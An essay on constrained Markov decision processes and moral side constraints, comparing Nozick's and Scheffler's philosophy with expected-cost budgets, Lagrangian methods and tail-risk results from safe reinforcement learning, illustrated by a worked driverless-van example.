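# Do expected-cost budgets in constrained Markov decision processes encode moral prohibitions?

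## What is a side constraint, and what is a constrained Markov decision process?

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of choices, earns rewards, and must keep a separate total, its cost, within a fixed budget on average. Engineers use CMDPs to plan for and train machines that should do a job well without doing too much damage. In moral philosophy, a side constraint is a limit on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, however good the goal. Both limit the pursuit of a goal, and some researchers have used CMDPs to write moral rules into machines. Whether that works depends on details that are easy to miss because both ideas are called constraints.

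### Rights as limits and rights as goals

The term "side constraint" comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, whose book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) begins with the claim that people have rights and that there are things nobody may do to them. Readers can interpret this claim in two different ways.

On one reading, respect for rights is a goal, and an agent should act to minimize the total number of rights violations, with grave ones weighted more heavily. Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights", after the theory that the right act is whichever produces the most happiness. He defended a different reading, on which rights limit each agent's conduct directly. An agent may not do what rights forbid in pursuit of any goal, even the goal of fewer rights violations in the world.

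The usual example for distinguishing a utilitarianism of rights from the side-constraint view is a sheriff in a town that is about to riot. In lecture notes from Pomona College, ten innocent people will die unless the sheriff executes one innocent person. LibreTexts' *Anarchy, State, and Utopia (Robert Nozick)* describes a close variant in which someone punishes a person he knows to be innocent to calm a mob that would otherwise violate even more rights. Suppose the sheriff can have a man executed by framing him for the crime that enraged the town, and that every killing of an innocent person counts as one violation of equal weight. A utilitarian of rights would frame the man, since that results in one violation instead of ten. On the side-constraint view, the sheriff may not frame him, even to prevent the ten killings.

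Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* gives a schematic case in which A may not kill B even if that is the only way to stop W from killing X, Y and Z. If A refrains, W breaks the constraint three times and A does not break it at all. Nozick's rights are negative, meaning that they forbid certain treatment of people but do not, by themselves, require anyone to come to the rescue. They therefore don't give the sheriff a duty to protect the ten, which would make him do wrong either way, and he can respect everyone's rights by refraining.

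Consequentialists, who judge acts by how good a world they bring about, can count the framing of an innocent man as very bad in itself, apart from the death. They will then refuse to frame him in nearly every realistic case. But in a case Rawling discusses in *Deontology*, killing one innocent person to quell a riot is the only way to prevent many other people from killing innocents to quell riots. A consequentialist who thinks such killings bad in themselves now has a reason to commit one, since that leaves fewer of them, while someone who regards them as off limits still refuses. A heavy penalty on an act therefore does not amount to a prohibition, at least when the penalties for several such acts are added together.

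Nozick defended limits of this kind by appealing to the fact that people are separate. A person may sensibly accept some pain now to avoid worse pain later, because the same person suffers and benefits. When a society sacrifices one member for the others, the person sacrificed gains nothing, and there is no larger being who benefits overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that this is too quick, because a utilitarian can think that less suffering is better than more, whoever suffers, without believing in any such being. Even if another person's gain does not make up for my loss, it also doesn't follow that nobody may impose that loss on me. Nozick needs this second claim, and the entry judges that he offers suggestive material for it but no compelling case.

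### Scheffler's definition and his paradox

Samuel Scheffler's *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, a 1985 reply to the philosopher Philippa Foot, gives a definition precise enough to test a formal model against. An agent-centred restriction is, roughly, a rule that it is at least sometimes impermissible to break even when doing so would minimise total violations of the same rule and have no other morally relevant consequences. In such a case, the agent's choice matters morally only through its effect on how many violations occur, yet the rule sometimes requires the agent to allow more of them.

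Scheffler grants that such rules are part of ordinary morality and have great appeal, but he also finds them paradoxical. If the acts they forbid are objectionable, he asks, how can it be wrong to make sure as few of them as possible occur?

Foot had tried to dissolve the puzzle by arguing that talk of "better" and "worse" states of affairs has a place in morality where benevolence is free to operate, as when a rescuer chooses between saving a small group and a large one. Where justice forbids an act, she held, the question whether the world containing that act would be better has no clear sense. Scheffler doubts this for several reasons. Non-consequentialists often say that violating someone's rights would produce better results, and everyone understands them. The puzzle also doesn't require the idea of an overall better world, only a count of violations and the modest premise that none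 would be preferable to some. And if the consequentialist's question were nearly meaningless, it would be hard to explain why it troubles so many people who reject consequentialism.

Scheffler traces the paradox to maximizing rationality, a principle that almost everyone relies on outside philosophy. It holds that if a goal is worth achieving, and one of two options is certain to achieve it better, then other things being equal it is rational to take that option. A defender of restrictions might answer that morality never set the goal of fewer violations overall, and gives each person only the goal of committing none. Scheffler thinks standard deontologists cannot say this, because they also want to tell people not to commit violations that would benefit them. Justifying this requires a standpoint from which it matters that violations do not happen. Egoists avoid the paradox because they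 claim no such standpoint. Deontologists could still try to find a rationale for the restrictions beyond the badness of what they forbid, or to show that practical reason includes more than maximizing. Scheffler leaves both options open and completes neither.

An agent in a decision process is a maximiser by construction, so the paradox applies directly to it. A model of a prohibition must be tested on a case where one violation would prevent several, to see whether the model still rules that violation out.

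Moral theories that contain such restrictions belong to deontology, the family of views on which some acts are wrong whatever good they would do. In the familiar forms that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes, each agent must obey the norms but need not maximise how often people obey them. Deontologists disagree about how strict the norms are. An absolute deontologist allows no exceptions. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, give the example of traditional Roman Catholic teaching, on which one may never intentionally kill an innocent person. A moderate deontologist allows someone to break a constraint when that is the only way to avert a catastrophe. According to Rawling, the absolutist holds that the reason against killing an innocent has infinite strength, while the moderate holds that it has a finite strength that can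 still exceed the value of not killing. In a footnote, Nozick left open an exception for avoiding "catastrophic moral horror".

Absolutists and moderates both accept agent-centred restrictions in Scheffler's sense, because his definition requires only that breaking a rule sometimes be wrong even when it would reduce the total number of violations of that rule. A moderate who would let the sheriff frame one man to save ten thousand people, but not to save ten, still forbids some such violations. So a formal model that fails Scheffler's test cannot be defended on the grounds that few people are absolutists.

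### A van, a crossing and a budget

A simple example, which can be calculated by hand, illustrates the formal half. A driverless delivery van starts each run at a depot. It can take the main road to the customer or a shortcut that leads to a busy pedestrian crossing. At the crossing, it can wait until the people have gone or push through among them, but the rule forbids pushing through.

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes such a problem with a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$ for each step, and a distribution $\beta$ over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The table gives the full MDP for the van, plus a column of costs that we will use shortly.

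| State | Action | Leads to | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | Main road | Customer | 6 | 0 |
| Depot | Short cut | Crossing | 0 | 0 |
| Crossing | Wait | Customer | 4 | 0 |
| Crossing | Push through | Customer | 10 | 1 |

Every transition here has probability 1. If the crossing were empty on half of all days, the short cut would lead to the busy crossing with probability 1/2 and to the customer with probability 1/2.

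A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. It is deterministic if all those probabilities are 0 or 1. Write $p$ for the probability that the van takes the short cut and $q$ for the probability that it pushes through once it is at the crossing; these two numbers fix its policy completely. The expected total reward of a policy is

$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

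where the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later steps count for less. The van's runs last two steps at most, so $\gamma$ can be 1. Its expected reward is then $6(1-p)+p\,[4(1-q)+10q]$, which simplifies to $6-2p+6pq$. With nothing to hold it back, the best policy sets $p=q=1$. The van takes the short cut, pushes through and earns 10.

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost $c(s,a)$ for each step and a budget $d$. The agent's problem becomes

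$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d,$$

where $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected total cost, defined just as $J_r(\pi)$ is but with $c$ in place of $r$. In the van's table pushing through costs 1 and everything else costs 0, so $J_c(\pi)=pq$ is the expected number of violations per run. A budget of $d=0.2$ permits one violation in every five runs on average. There can be several kinds of cost, each with its own budget. Some authors, among them Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, write the constraint the other way up, as a utility that must reach at least a threshold; a change of sign turns one form into the other.

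### Occupancy measures and the linear program

The van's reward contains the product $pq$, and in longer problems such products pile up, because the chance of doing something late in a run depends on every choice that led there. There is a change of variables that removes them. In place of the probabilities of choosing, work with how often each thing happens. The occupancy measure of a policy is

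$$\rho^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t=s,\;a_t=a),$$

the expected, discounted number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. (Many texts multiply this by $1-\gamma$ so that the entries add up to 1.) A van that tosses a fair coin at the depot, and another at the crossing if it gets there, takes the main road 0.5 times per run, the short cut 0.5 times, waits 0.25 times and pushes through 0.25 times.

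Total reward and total cost are now plain weighted sums:

$$J_r(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\rho^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a),\qquad J_c(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\rho^\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

For the coin-tossing van the first comes to $0.5\times6+0.25\times4+0.25\times10=6.5$ and the second to 0.25, which is over a budget of 0.2.

Only some lists of numbers are possible occupancy measures. The entries cannot be negative, and the visits have to balance. For every state $s$,

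$$\sum_a \rho(s,a)=\beta(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a').$$

The left side is the number of times the agent acts in $s$, and the right side is the number of times it starts there plus the number of times it arrives there. Any list that satisfies these conditions is the occupancy measure of some policy, and dividing recovers that policy: $\pi(a\mid s)=\rho(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')$ in every state that the agent visits. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a short proof that policies that look only at the current state can match the expected reward and cost of any other policy. If we compute the occupancy measure of any policy, even one that remembers its whole history, and divide in the same way, the resulting policy looks only at the current state and has the same occupancy measure, and therefore the same expected reward and cost.

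So the constrained problem is a linear program, that is, the maximisation of a linear function under linear equations and inequalities: choose $\rho\ge0$ to maximise $\sum\rho r$, subject to the balance equations and $\sum\rho c\le d$. For the van, write $x_M$, $x_S$, $x_W$ and $x_P$ for the frequencies of main road, short cut, waiting and pushing through:

$$\max\;6x_M+4x_W+10x_P\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_M+x_S=1,\quad x_W+x_P=x_S,\quad x_P\le0.2.$$

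Substituting the two equations into the objective leaves $6-2x_W+4x_P$, so the van should never wait and should push through as often as the budget permits. The solution is $x_M=0.8$, $x_S=0.2$, $x_W=0$ and $x_P=0.2$, with an expected reward of 6.8. Dividing each variable by the total for its state gives the policy. The van takes the short cut at the depot with probability 0.2 and pushes through at the crossing with probability $0.2/0.2=1$.

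This best policy randomizes, and no deterministic policy within the budget does as well. Always taking the main road earns 6. Taking the short cut and waiting earns 4. Taking the short cut and pushing through earns 10 but costs 1, five times the budget. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic policy among its best ones, and the course notes *Linear programming formulation* explain why. A linear program reaches its optimum at a corner of the set of permitted solutions, where the number of non-zero entries is at most the number of constraints. With one balance equation per state, that leaves one action for each state the agent visits. A budget adds one constraint and so allows one more non-zero entry, which lets the policy randomize between two actions in a single state. The van problem has two balance equations and a budget, and its solution has three non-zero entries. The optimum mixes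 a deterministic policy that stays under the budget with one that exceeds it, in the proportion that makes the expected cost equal the budget.

How much this matters in practice is debatable. The blog post shows that the loss from requiring a deterministic policy can be as large as the difference between the best policy and the worst. It also shows that even checking whether some deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently on large problems. But the post concedes that it is hard to persuade people to accept randomisation. An engineer who has to account for a machine's conduct will not want to explain that it chose an action at random.

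A second peculiarity of CMDPs is that the best policy can depend on where runs begin. An ordinary MDP has one policy that is best from every starting point. Tercan and Ozay stress that a CMDP in general does not, so a change in the starting distribution can mean solving the problem again. If half of the van's runs now begin at the crossing, after a pick-up nearby, with everything else unchanged, the balance equations become $x_M+x_S=0.5$ and $x_W+x_P=0.5+x_S$, and the optimum is $x_M=0.5$, $x_S=0$, $x_W=0.3$ and $x_P=0.2$. From the depot the van always takes the main road. At the crossing it pushes through with probability $0.2/0.5=0.4$, where before it did so every time. How the van treats the people at the crossing therefore depends on where its other runs begin, whereas Nozick's side constraints do not depend on this.

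### From telephone networks to safe learning

Most people now cite this theory in the form Eitan Altman gave it in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). The book characterizes the occupancy measures an agent can achieve, reduces the control problem to a linear program, derives the program's dual by a Lagrangian method (which includes cost in the objective with a weight), and extends the results to infinite sets of states and actions. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) relies on the book for the linear program and for the result that policies need no memory. Parts of the theory are older than the book. *Denumerable constrained Markov decision processes and finite approximations* (1994) had already treated discounted problems with countably many states.

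The model comes from engineering. Tercan and Ozay list operations research, robotics, telecommunications and finance among its applications, and energy consumption, risk levels and time budgets among the limits it handles. A limit on the expected total makes sense for a resource such as energy, because units are interchangeable and using a little more today is no loss if a little less is used tomorrow.

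Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a machine learns a policy by trial and error without knowing the transition probabilities in advance, adopted CMDPs to state what a learner must avoid. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) say CMDPs suit this purpose because they inherit many classical results about planning in MDPs and can express several notions of safety. They illustrate their own method with a car that has to reach a goal among obstacles, where the learner doesn't know beforehand how the car will respond to the controls. They fault many earlier algorithms for guaranteeing safety only once learning has converged, and they set the stricter requirement that the constraint hold in every training episode. But the constraint on the policy $\pi_n$ used in episode $n$ is still $J_c(\pi_n)\le d$, so a policy counts as safe when its expected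 cost is within the budget, even though the cost of a particular drive may exceed it.

A side constraint prohibits particular acts, such as the sheriff's framing of this man. To make the van respect one, a designer would require $\pi(a\mid s)=0$ for every state $s$ and every forbidden action $a$. A cost budget instead sets a single limit, $\sum\rho c\le d$, on a policy's expected total cost, which combines the costs of every step in every possible run. The van that starts at the depot with a budget of 0.2 satisfies that inequality exactly, yet it drives into the pedestrians' path every time it reaches the crossing. Can any cost function and budget make the condition on the total equivalent to the condition on acts, and would they stay equivalent in Scheffler's cases, where one violation now would prevent several others?

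## What does a limit on average cost allow?

The expected total cost $J_c(\pi)$ combines costs at several levels. It adds up the costs of each step in an episode (one run of the task), weights each possible episode by its probability, and weights each starting situation by how common it is. Researchers who study agents that are still learning often also add up the costs of all the policies the agent tries. At each level, good conduct in one place can make up for a violation in another.

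### Steps and episodes

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested safe-learning algorithms on simulated robots, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps and a cost budget of 25. In the tasks where the robot has to run, each step above a speed limit costs 1 and other steps cost nothing. A robot that runs for the full 1,000 steps may speed on 25 of them. It makes no difference whether those steps are consecutive or scattered, or whether the robot had a pressing reason to speed.

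Discounting loosens the limit further. With $\gamma=0.99$, a violation at step 500 counts for $0.99^{500}\approx0.007$ of a violation at the start. If the budget of 25 applied to discounted cost, a robot could keep to the speed limit for the first 138 steps and break it on all of the remaining 862, since

$$\sum_{t=138}^{999}0.99^t\approx24.98.$$

Tetteh and Fleming report undiscounted totals, but the algorithms they test learn from discounted estimates, so an agent learns to limit a somewhat different quantity from the one the evaluation measures. Discounting makes sense for money, because a payment due later is cheaper to meet. It is harder to see why a pedestrian endangered late in the van's route should count for less than one endangered early.

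Expected cost is also an average over episodes. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well below the budget of 25, although one episode in ten incurs four times the budget. A policy could even break the rule on all 1,000 steps of one episode in forty, follow it in the others, and still meet the budget with a mean cost of exactly 25.

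To measure what the mean hides, they use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over a stated worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. If $C$ is the cost of an episode and $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the $u$-quantile, the level that a fraction $u$ of episodes stay at or below, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}F_C^{-1}(u)\,du.$$

With 100 recorded episodes and $\alpha=0.1$, $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}(C)$ is the average of the ten highest costs, which is 100 in the example. A limit on the mean also limits this average. Because costs are non-negative, the worst tenth of episodes cannot contribute more than the total, so $0.1\times\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}(C)\le\mathbb{E}[C]$. If the mean is 25, the worst tenth can average at most 250.

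An agent with a lower mean cost can still exceed its budget more often. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on agents that adapt to a new task from their recent history, gives an example. On a simulated running robot, a baseline called A-Lag had a lower mean cost than the paper's own method, Safe AD, but went over budget more often. The paper therefore also reports the excess cost, $\mathbb{E}[(C-d)_+]$, where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise. This equals the share of episodes that go over budget multiplied by the average amount by which they go over. An agent that rarely goes over by a lot can therefore have the same excess cost as one that often goes over by a little. On another robot, A-Lag exceeded the budget in 18% of episodes, by about 12 on average, and Safe AD in 36%, by about 6, so both had an excess cost of about 2.2.

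### Five algorithms and their worst episodes

Tetteh and Fleming first measured how large the tail is for five standard algorithms, each of which aims to keep mean cost at or below 25. Three of them, called "Lagrangian", take a general-purpose learning algorithm and add a penalty for cost, whose weight they adjust during training. The other two, FOCOPS and constrained policy optimization (CPO), build the constraint into each update of the policy. The tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated robot problems. In the three navigation tasks, the robot has to move around among hazards. After training, each policy ran for 100 new episodes, each with a new layout. All five algorithms were tested on the PointGoal1 task, and the results here are averages over three or four training runs per algorithm.

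| Algorithm | Reward per episode | Mean cost | Average cost of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

On the two harder tasks, PointGoal2 and PointButton1, the tested algorithms had mean costs between 51 and 87 overall and between 246 and 455 in their worst tenths. Across all three tasks, the mean cost in the worst tenth was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget.

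Eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task had a mean cost above the budget of 25. Because the agents in those eight broke the constraint, their results are evidence about learning algorithms and show little about what an average budget permits. Tetteh and Fleming point out that, with neural networks, penalizing cost does not guarantee that the mean stays within the budget.

CPO is the exception. Its mean cost of 19 satisfies the constraint, but the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 139, or 5.6 times the budget, and produced nearly three quarters of all the cost. Two later results, on a navigation task called PointPush1, show the same pattern. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean of 8, and its worst tenth averaged 76. OQ-SAC, Tetteh and Fleming's own adaptation, had a mean of 20, and its worst tenth averaged 204 and produced almost all the cost. All three policies earned little or no reward,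 however, so none is close to the best policy under the constraint. They show that an agent can meet a limit on average cost even when its worst episodes far exceed that limit. Whether the best policy within the budget would also have such episodes depends on the task, because the constraint doesn't distinguish between policies with the same mean cost.

Could a designer simply tighten the constraint? Tetteh and Fleming went through 38 training runs on PointGoal1 and PointButton1, each with a single random seed, which fall into four groups:

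- Thirteen runs learned to predict which states the robot could still keep safe. Most pursued reward only in those states, and elsewhere tried to get out of danger.
- Four runs told the robot how much of its budget was left and replaced the reward with a penalty once it had overspent.
- Twelve runs set the price on cost by the worst of the recent episodes.
- Nine runs predicted the whole distribution of future cost for each action and penalised its upper end.

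None of the fully evaluated policies brought the worst tenth down to 25. On PointGoal1, reward fell towards zero as the penalties grew, but the worst tenth stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, the worst tenth stayed between 200 and 420, again with almost no reward. The robots still committed violations even when they made almost no progress on the task. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards may lie where the task requires the robot to go, so a penalty that discourages entering them also discourages doing the task, but their runs do not isolate the cause.

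Results were much better on the running tasks. OQ-SAC kept the worst tenth within 25 on every seed in three of the four tasks, and on four of five seeds in the other, where the remaining seed reached 28.3. This did not require special attention to the tail, since a variant that penalised only mean cost also succeeded on both tasks where Tetteh and Fleming tried it. SAC-Lagrangian, trained towards a mean of 10 or 5 instead of 25, succeeded on the same two tasks in single-seed tests. Tetteh and Fleming connect the difference to how often an episode can combine low cost with high reward. On HalfCheetah, one of the running tasks, all 200 recorded episodes of an OQ-SAC policy stayed within the budget with high reward, whereas only 7% of episodes on PointButton1 did so.

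They concede that every success was a running task and every failure a navigation task, so some other difference between the two may be responsible. A small test within PointGoal1 gives their explanation some support. With one, four and eight hazards, reward stayed near 27 while the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes rose from 41 to 82 and then to 177. But the setting with two hazards broke the pattern. Its worst tenth averaged 116, although 94% of its episodes were within the budget.

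The budget also contributes less to the good results than it may seem to. OQ-SAC keeps the penalty weight on cost fixed throughout training, and the budget of 25 does not appear in its objective. On HalfCheetah its mean cost was 0, so it used none of the budget. If speeding increased its reward, an agent that solved the constrained problem exactly would have used all 25 violations.

### Starting situations

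Suppose that a tempting situation arises with probability $\beta$ per episode. In it the agent can break a rule and gain some extra reward $g>0$. Each violation costs 1, no other situation carries any cost, and the budget is 0.3. If the agent breaks the rule with probability $v$ whenever the situation arises, its expected cost is $\beta v$ and its expected gain is $\beta v g$. The gain grows with $v$, so the best policy makes $v$ as large as the budget permits:

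$$v=\min\left(1,\frac{0.3}{\beta}\right).$$

| How often the situation arises ($\beta$) | Chance of a violation when it does ($v$) | Violations per episode ($\beta v$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

As with the van at the crossing, what the agent does depends on how often other episodes lead to the same place, even though the act and whoever it harms are the same in every row. An agent that stands to gain little by breaking the rule also breaks it as often as one that stands to gain a lot, provided the first has no better use for its budget.

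The last column should worry a designer, because making the temptation rarer, from every episode to three in ten, does not reduce the number of violations. The agent becomes more likely to break the rule in the episodes where the temptation remains. Violations fall only when $\beta$ drops below 0.3, and by then the agent breaks the rule every time it can. The same arithmetic applies wherever a budget averages over starting points, such as the prompts that users send to a language model.

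The example closely resembles one in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, where the agent starts on the left with probability $\beta$ and on the right otherwise. The constraint there counts a move from left to right as $-1$ and a start on the right as $+1$, and requires the expected total to be at least zero. Starts on the right therefore offset moves from the left. When $\beta$ is above one half, the best policy makes the penalised move with probability $(1-\beta)/\beta$, which is two thirds at $\beta=0.6$ and zero at $\beta=1$.

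A budget doesn't have to average over situations. Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, study a learner that sees the conditions of each episode in advance (for a drone, its starting state and payload) and picks one of several ready-made controllers. They note that under an average budget the best policy may exceed the limit in some conditions if it stays below it in others. They also give a version that applies the limit separately to each set of conditions. This version requires a policy that stays below the limit by some margin in all conditions, which a known safe fallback usually provides in control engineering. A separate limit of 0.3 for the tempting situation would fix $v$ at 0.3 whatever the value of $\beta$, so the agent's conduct would no longer depend on how common the situation is. The agent could still break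 the rule on three occasions out of ten.

### Plans that come apart on the way

In an ordinary MDP, an optimal policy stays optimal from every state it reaches. This property, Bellman's principle, lets planners work backwards from the end of a task. Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that under a limit on expected frequencies, the only optimal policy may violate this principle.

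Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) work through his example in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*. The agent may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, in expectation. With probability one half, it enters a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states whatever it does. Otherwise it reaches a fork, where one branch pays \$10 a step and the other pays \$20 a step but puts the agent in bad states 10% of the time. Taking the \$20 branch would bring the overall expectation to $0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.1=0.15$, which is over the limit, so the plan has to take the \$10 branch. An agent that began at the fork could take the \$20 branch, since 10% is below 12.5%. An agent that arrives there under the original plan faces the same choice and knows it has escaped the bad region, but it must still take the \$10 branch because the overall expectation includes the time it might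 have spent in that region.

Chong and colleagues recover a form of Bellman's principle by letting the limit change along the way. The journey to the fork uses up 7.5 percentage points and leaves 5, and the original plan is optimal for that stricter limit. In their next example, the limit loosens instead. A person wants to spend no more than 30% of the time broke, in expectation, and has a tiny chance of winning the lottery, without which they cannot afford a yacht. If the chance of winning was below 1 in 11, the best plan after a win is to squander everything. Chong and colleagues write that "once we win we can do whatever we like without violating the constraint", since what happens after such a rare event barely changes the average.

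The lottery winner is in the same position as the agent in the first row of the table above. When $\beta=0.1$, the plan is to break the rule every time the tempting situation arises. Once the agent is in that situation, the plan's expected cost is 1, over three times the budget, so applying the original limit afresh would rule the plan out. When $\beta=0.6$, the plan is to break the rule half the time, whereas an agent that recalculated would break it 30% of the time. Recalculating at every state does not solve the problem in general, though. In Haviv's example, an agent that did so would take the \$20 branch and exceed the overall limit.

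A prohibition on an act avoids this difficulty, because an act that is forbidden when the agent makes its plan is still forbidden when the occasion comes, whatever else might have happened. Haviv proposed requiring the limit to hold, with probability 1, along every path the process may take. That rules out squandering the lottery money, but Chong and colleagues point out that it would also leave no permitted policy in his own example, because half the time chance takes the agent to the region with 20%. They argue that a constraint should cover only the consequences of decisions, and the agent at the fork has no control over the bad region. If the limit applied only to the two branches, the agent could take the \$20 one, and this would be optimal both at the outset and on arrival. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) instead replaces the limit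 on the expectation with a measure of the risk that remains at each stage, so that the best plan stays best as it unfolds.

### Training

Some of the policies that an agent tries while it is learning will cost more than the budget. Researchers judge a learning algorithm partly by how much it overspends in total. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, set out two ways to count. If the agent uses policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$, the totals after $K$ episodes are

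$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(J_c(\pi_k)-d\bigr)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(J_c(\pi_k)-d\bigr)_+ .$$

In the signed sum on the left, episodes under budget offset those over budget. The sum on the right counts only the overspending. Efroni and colleagues proved that for algorithms based on linear programming, the right-hand sum grows no faster than about $\sqrt{K}$, so the average overspend per episode shrinks towards zero. Most practitioners prefer Lagrangian algorithms because they scale to large problems, but for these Efroni and colleagues could bound only the signed sum. They left open whether a similar bound on the right-hand sum was possible.

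When only average cost is limited, rounds below the budget can cancel out rounds above it and hide frequent violations. Pandit and colleagues describe a learner whose expected cost is alternately $\epsilon$ above the budget and $\epsilon$ below it. The signed sum never exceeds $\epsilon$, but the learner exceeds the budget in half of all rounds, and the stricter sum, which counts only the excesses, grows to $\epsilon T/2$ after $T$ rounds. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, object that driving too carefully in one episode does not make up for crashing the car into a wall in the previous one. They also argue that the cancellation comes from the algorithms and is not an artefact of the proofs. A Lagrangian method increases the penalty on cost after the policy exceeds the budget and reduces it after the policy stays below, so the policy can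 keep swinging back and forth across the limit.

Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) answered Efroni's question in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. They obtained a $\sqrt{K}$ bound on the stricter sum with a modified Lagrangian method, though it is slow to compute. The 2024 paper got a faster algorithm by adding terms that damp the swings. Its bound is weak, growing roughly as $K^{0.93}$. Leaving constants aside, it guarantees only that a million episodes would bring the average overspend down to about 38% of where it began. Zuo, Wang and He (2026) improved on this in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*. Their algorithm starts with a wide safety margin inside the limit and narrows it as data accumulate, and the total overspend then stays nearly constant however long training lasts.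 They have in mind uses such as automated anaesthesia, where a few severe lapses may do irreversible harm even if later caution brings the average back down.

Pandit and colleagues designed a learner that keeps no running total of signed errors, so going over budget in one round can't be cancelled by staying under it in another. In each round, the learner uses its current estimates to choose the smallest penalty on cost that keeps the estimated cost within the budget. In tests with a simulated drone and a simulated building's heating and cooling, it exceeded the budget by 6 to 9 times less than two methods that do accumulate signed errors. On the drone task, it settled in fewer than 1,000 episodes, while the other two methods needed about 10,000.

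Researchers still use the looser, signed count. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) reports both the signed and strict totals, and notes that the signed total can be zero while the strict total grows in proportion to the number of episodes. It adds that its guarantees do not ensure that any particular training episode is safe.

The stricter sum doesn't let a policy under budget offset one over budget, but each term still contains $J_c(\pi_k)$, so a "constraint violation" here means an expected cost above the budget, not an act that breaks the rule. Under a budget of 25, the policy with ten costly episodes in a hundred contributes $(10-25)_+=0$ to the stricter sum, while its excess cost, which compares each episode with the budget before averaging, is $0.1\times75=7.5$. With a budget of 0.2, the delivery van could follow its best policy for a million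 episodes and push through among the pedestrians about 200,000 times, and its total constraint violation would still be zero.

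## Does the budget turn back into a weighted sum?

In a CMDP, the reward measures how well the agent does its job, and the budget limits the damage separately. This appears to keep harm out of the agent's goal. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recommend CMDPs partly for this reason, and compare the reward and cost functions to "do"s and "don't"s. Yet most algorithms for CMDPs begin by putting the cost back into the objective with a weight attached. If a budget amounts to no more than that weight, the agent is a consequentialist that counts violations as bad, and the riot cases showed that such an agent has no prohibitions.

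### The price of permitted cost

The weight enters through a function called the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi)-d\bigr),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

The Lagrangian $L$ starts from $J_r(\pi)$, subtracts $\lambda$ for every unit of expected cost above the budget, and adds $\lambda$ for every unit below. Suppose an opponent sees the agent's policy and then picks the multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ that makes $L$ as small as possible. If the policy is over budget, the opponent can make $L$ arbitrarily low by raising $\lambda$. If the policy is within the budget, the opponent can do no better than $\lambda=0$, which leaves the agent with $J_r(\pi)$. An agent that moves first and expects this opponent therefore solves exactly the constrained problem.

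Algorithms usually reverse the order of play, as in the formulation that Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, give:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;D(\lambda),\qquad\text{where}\quad D(\lambda)=\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda).$$

This is the dual problem. For a fixed $\lambda$, finding $D(\lambda)$ is useful in practice because it is an ordinary MDP with reward $r-\lambda c$, which standard methods can solve. For any policy within the budget, $L(\pi,\lambda)$ is at least $J_r(\pi)$, so each $D(\lambda)$ is an upper bound on the best reward achievable within the budget. The dual problem is to find the lowest of these bounds.

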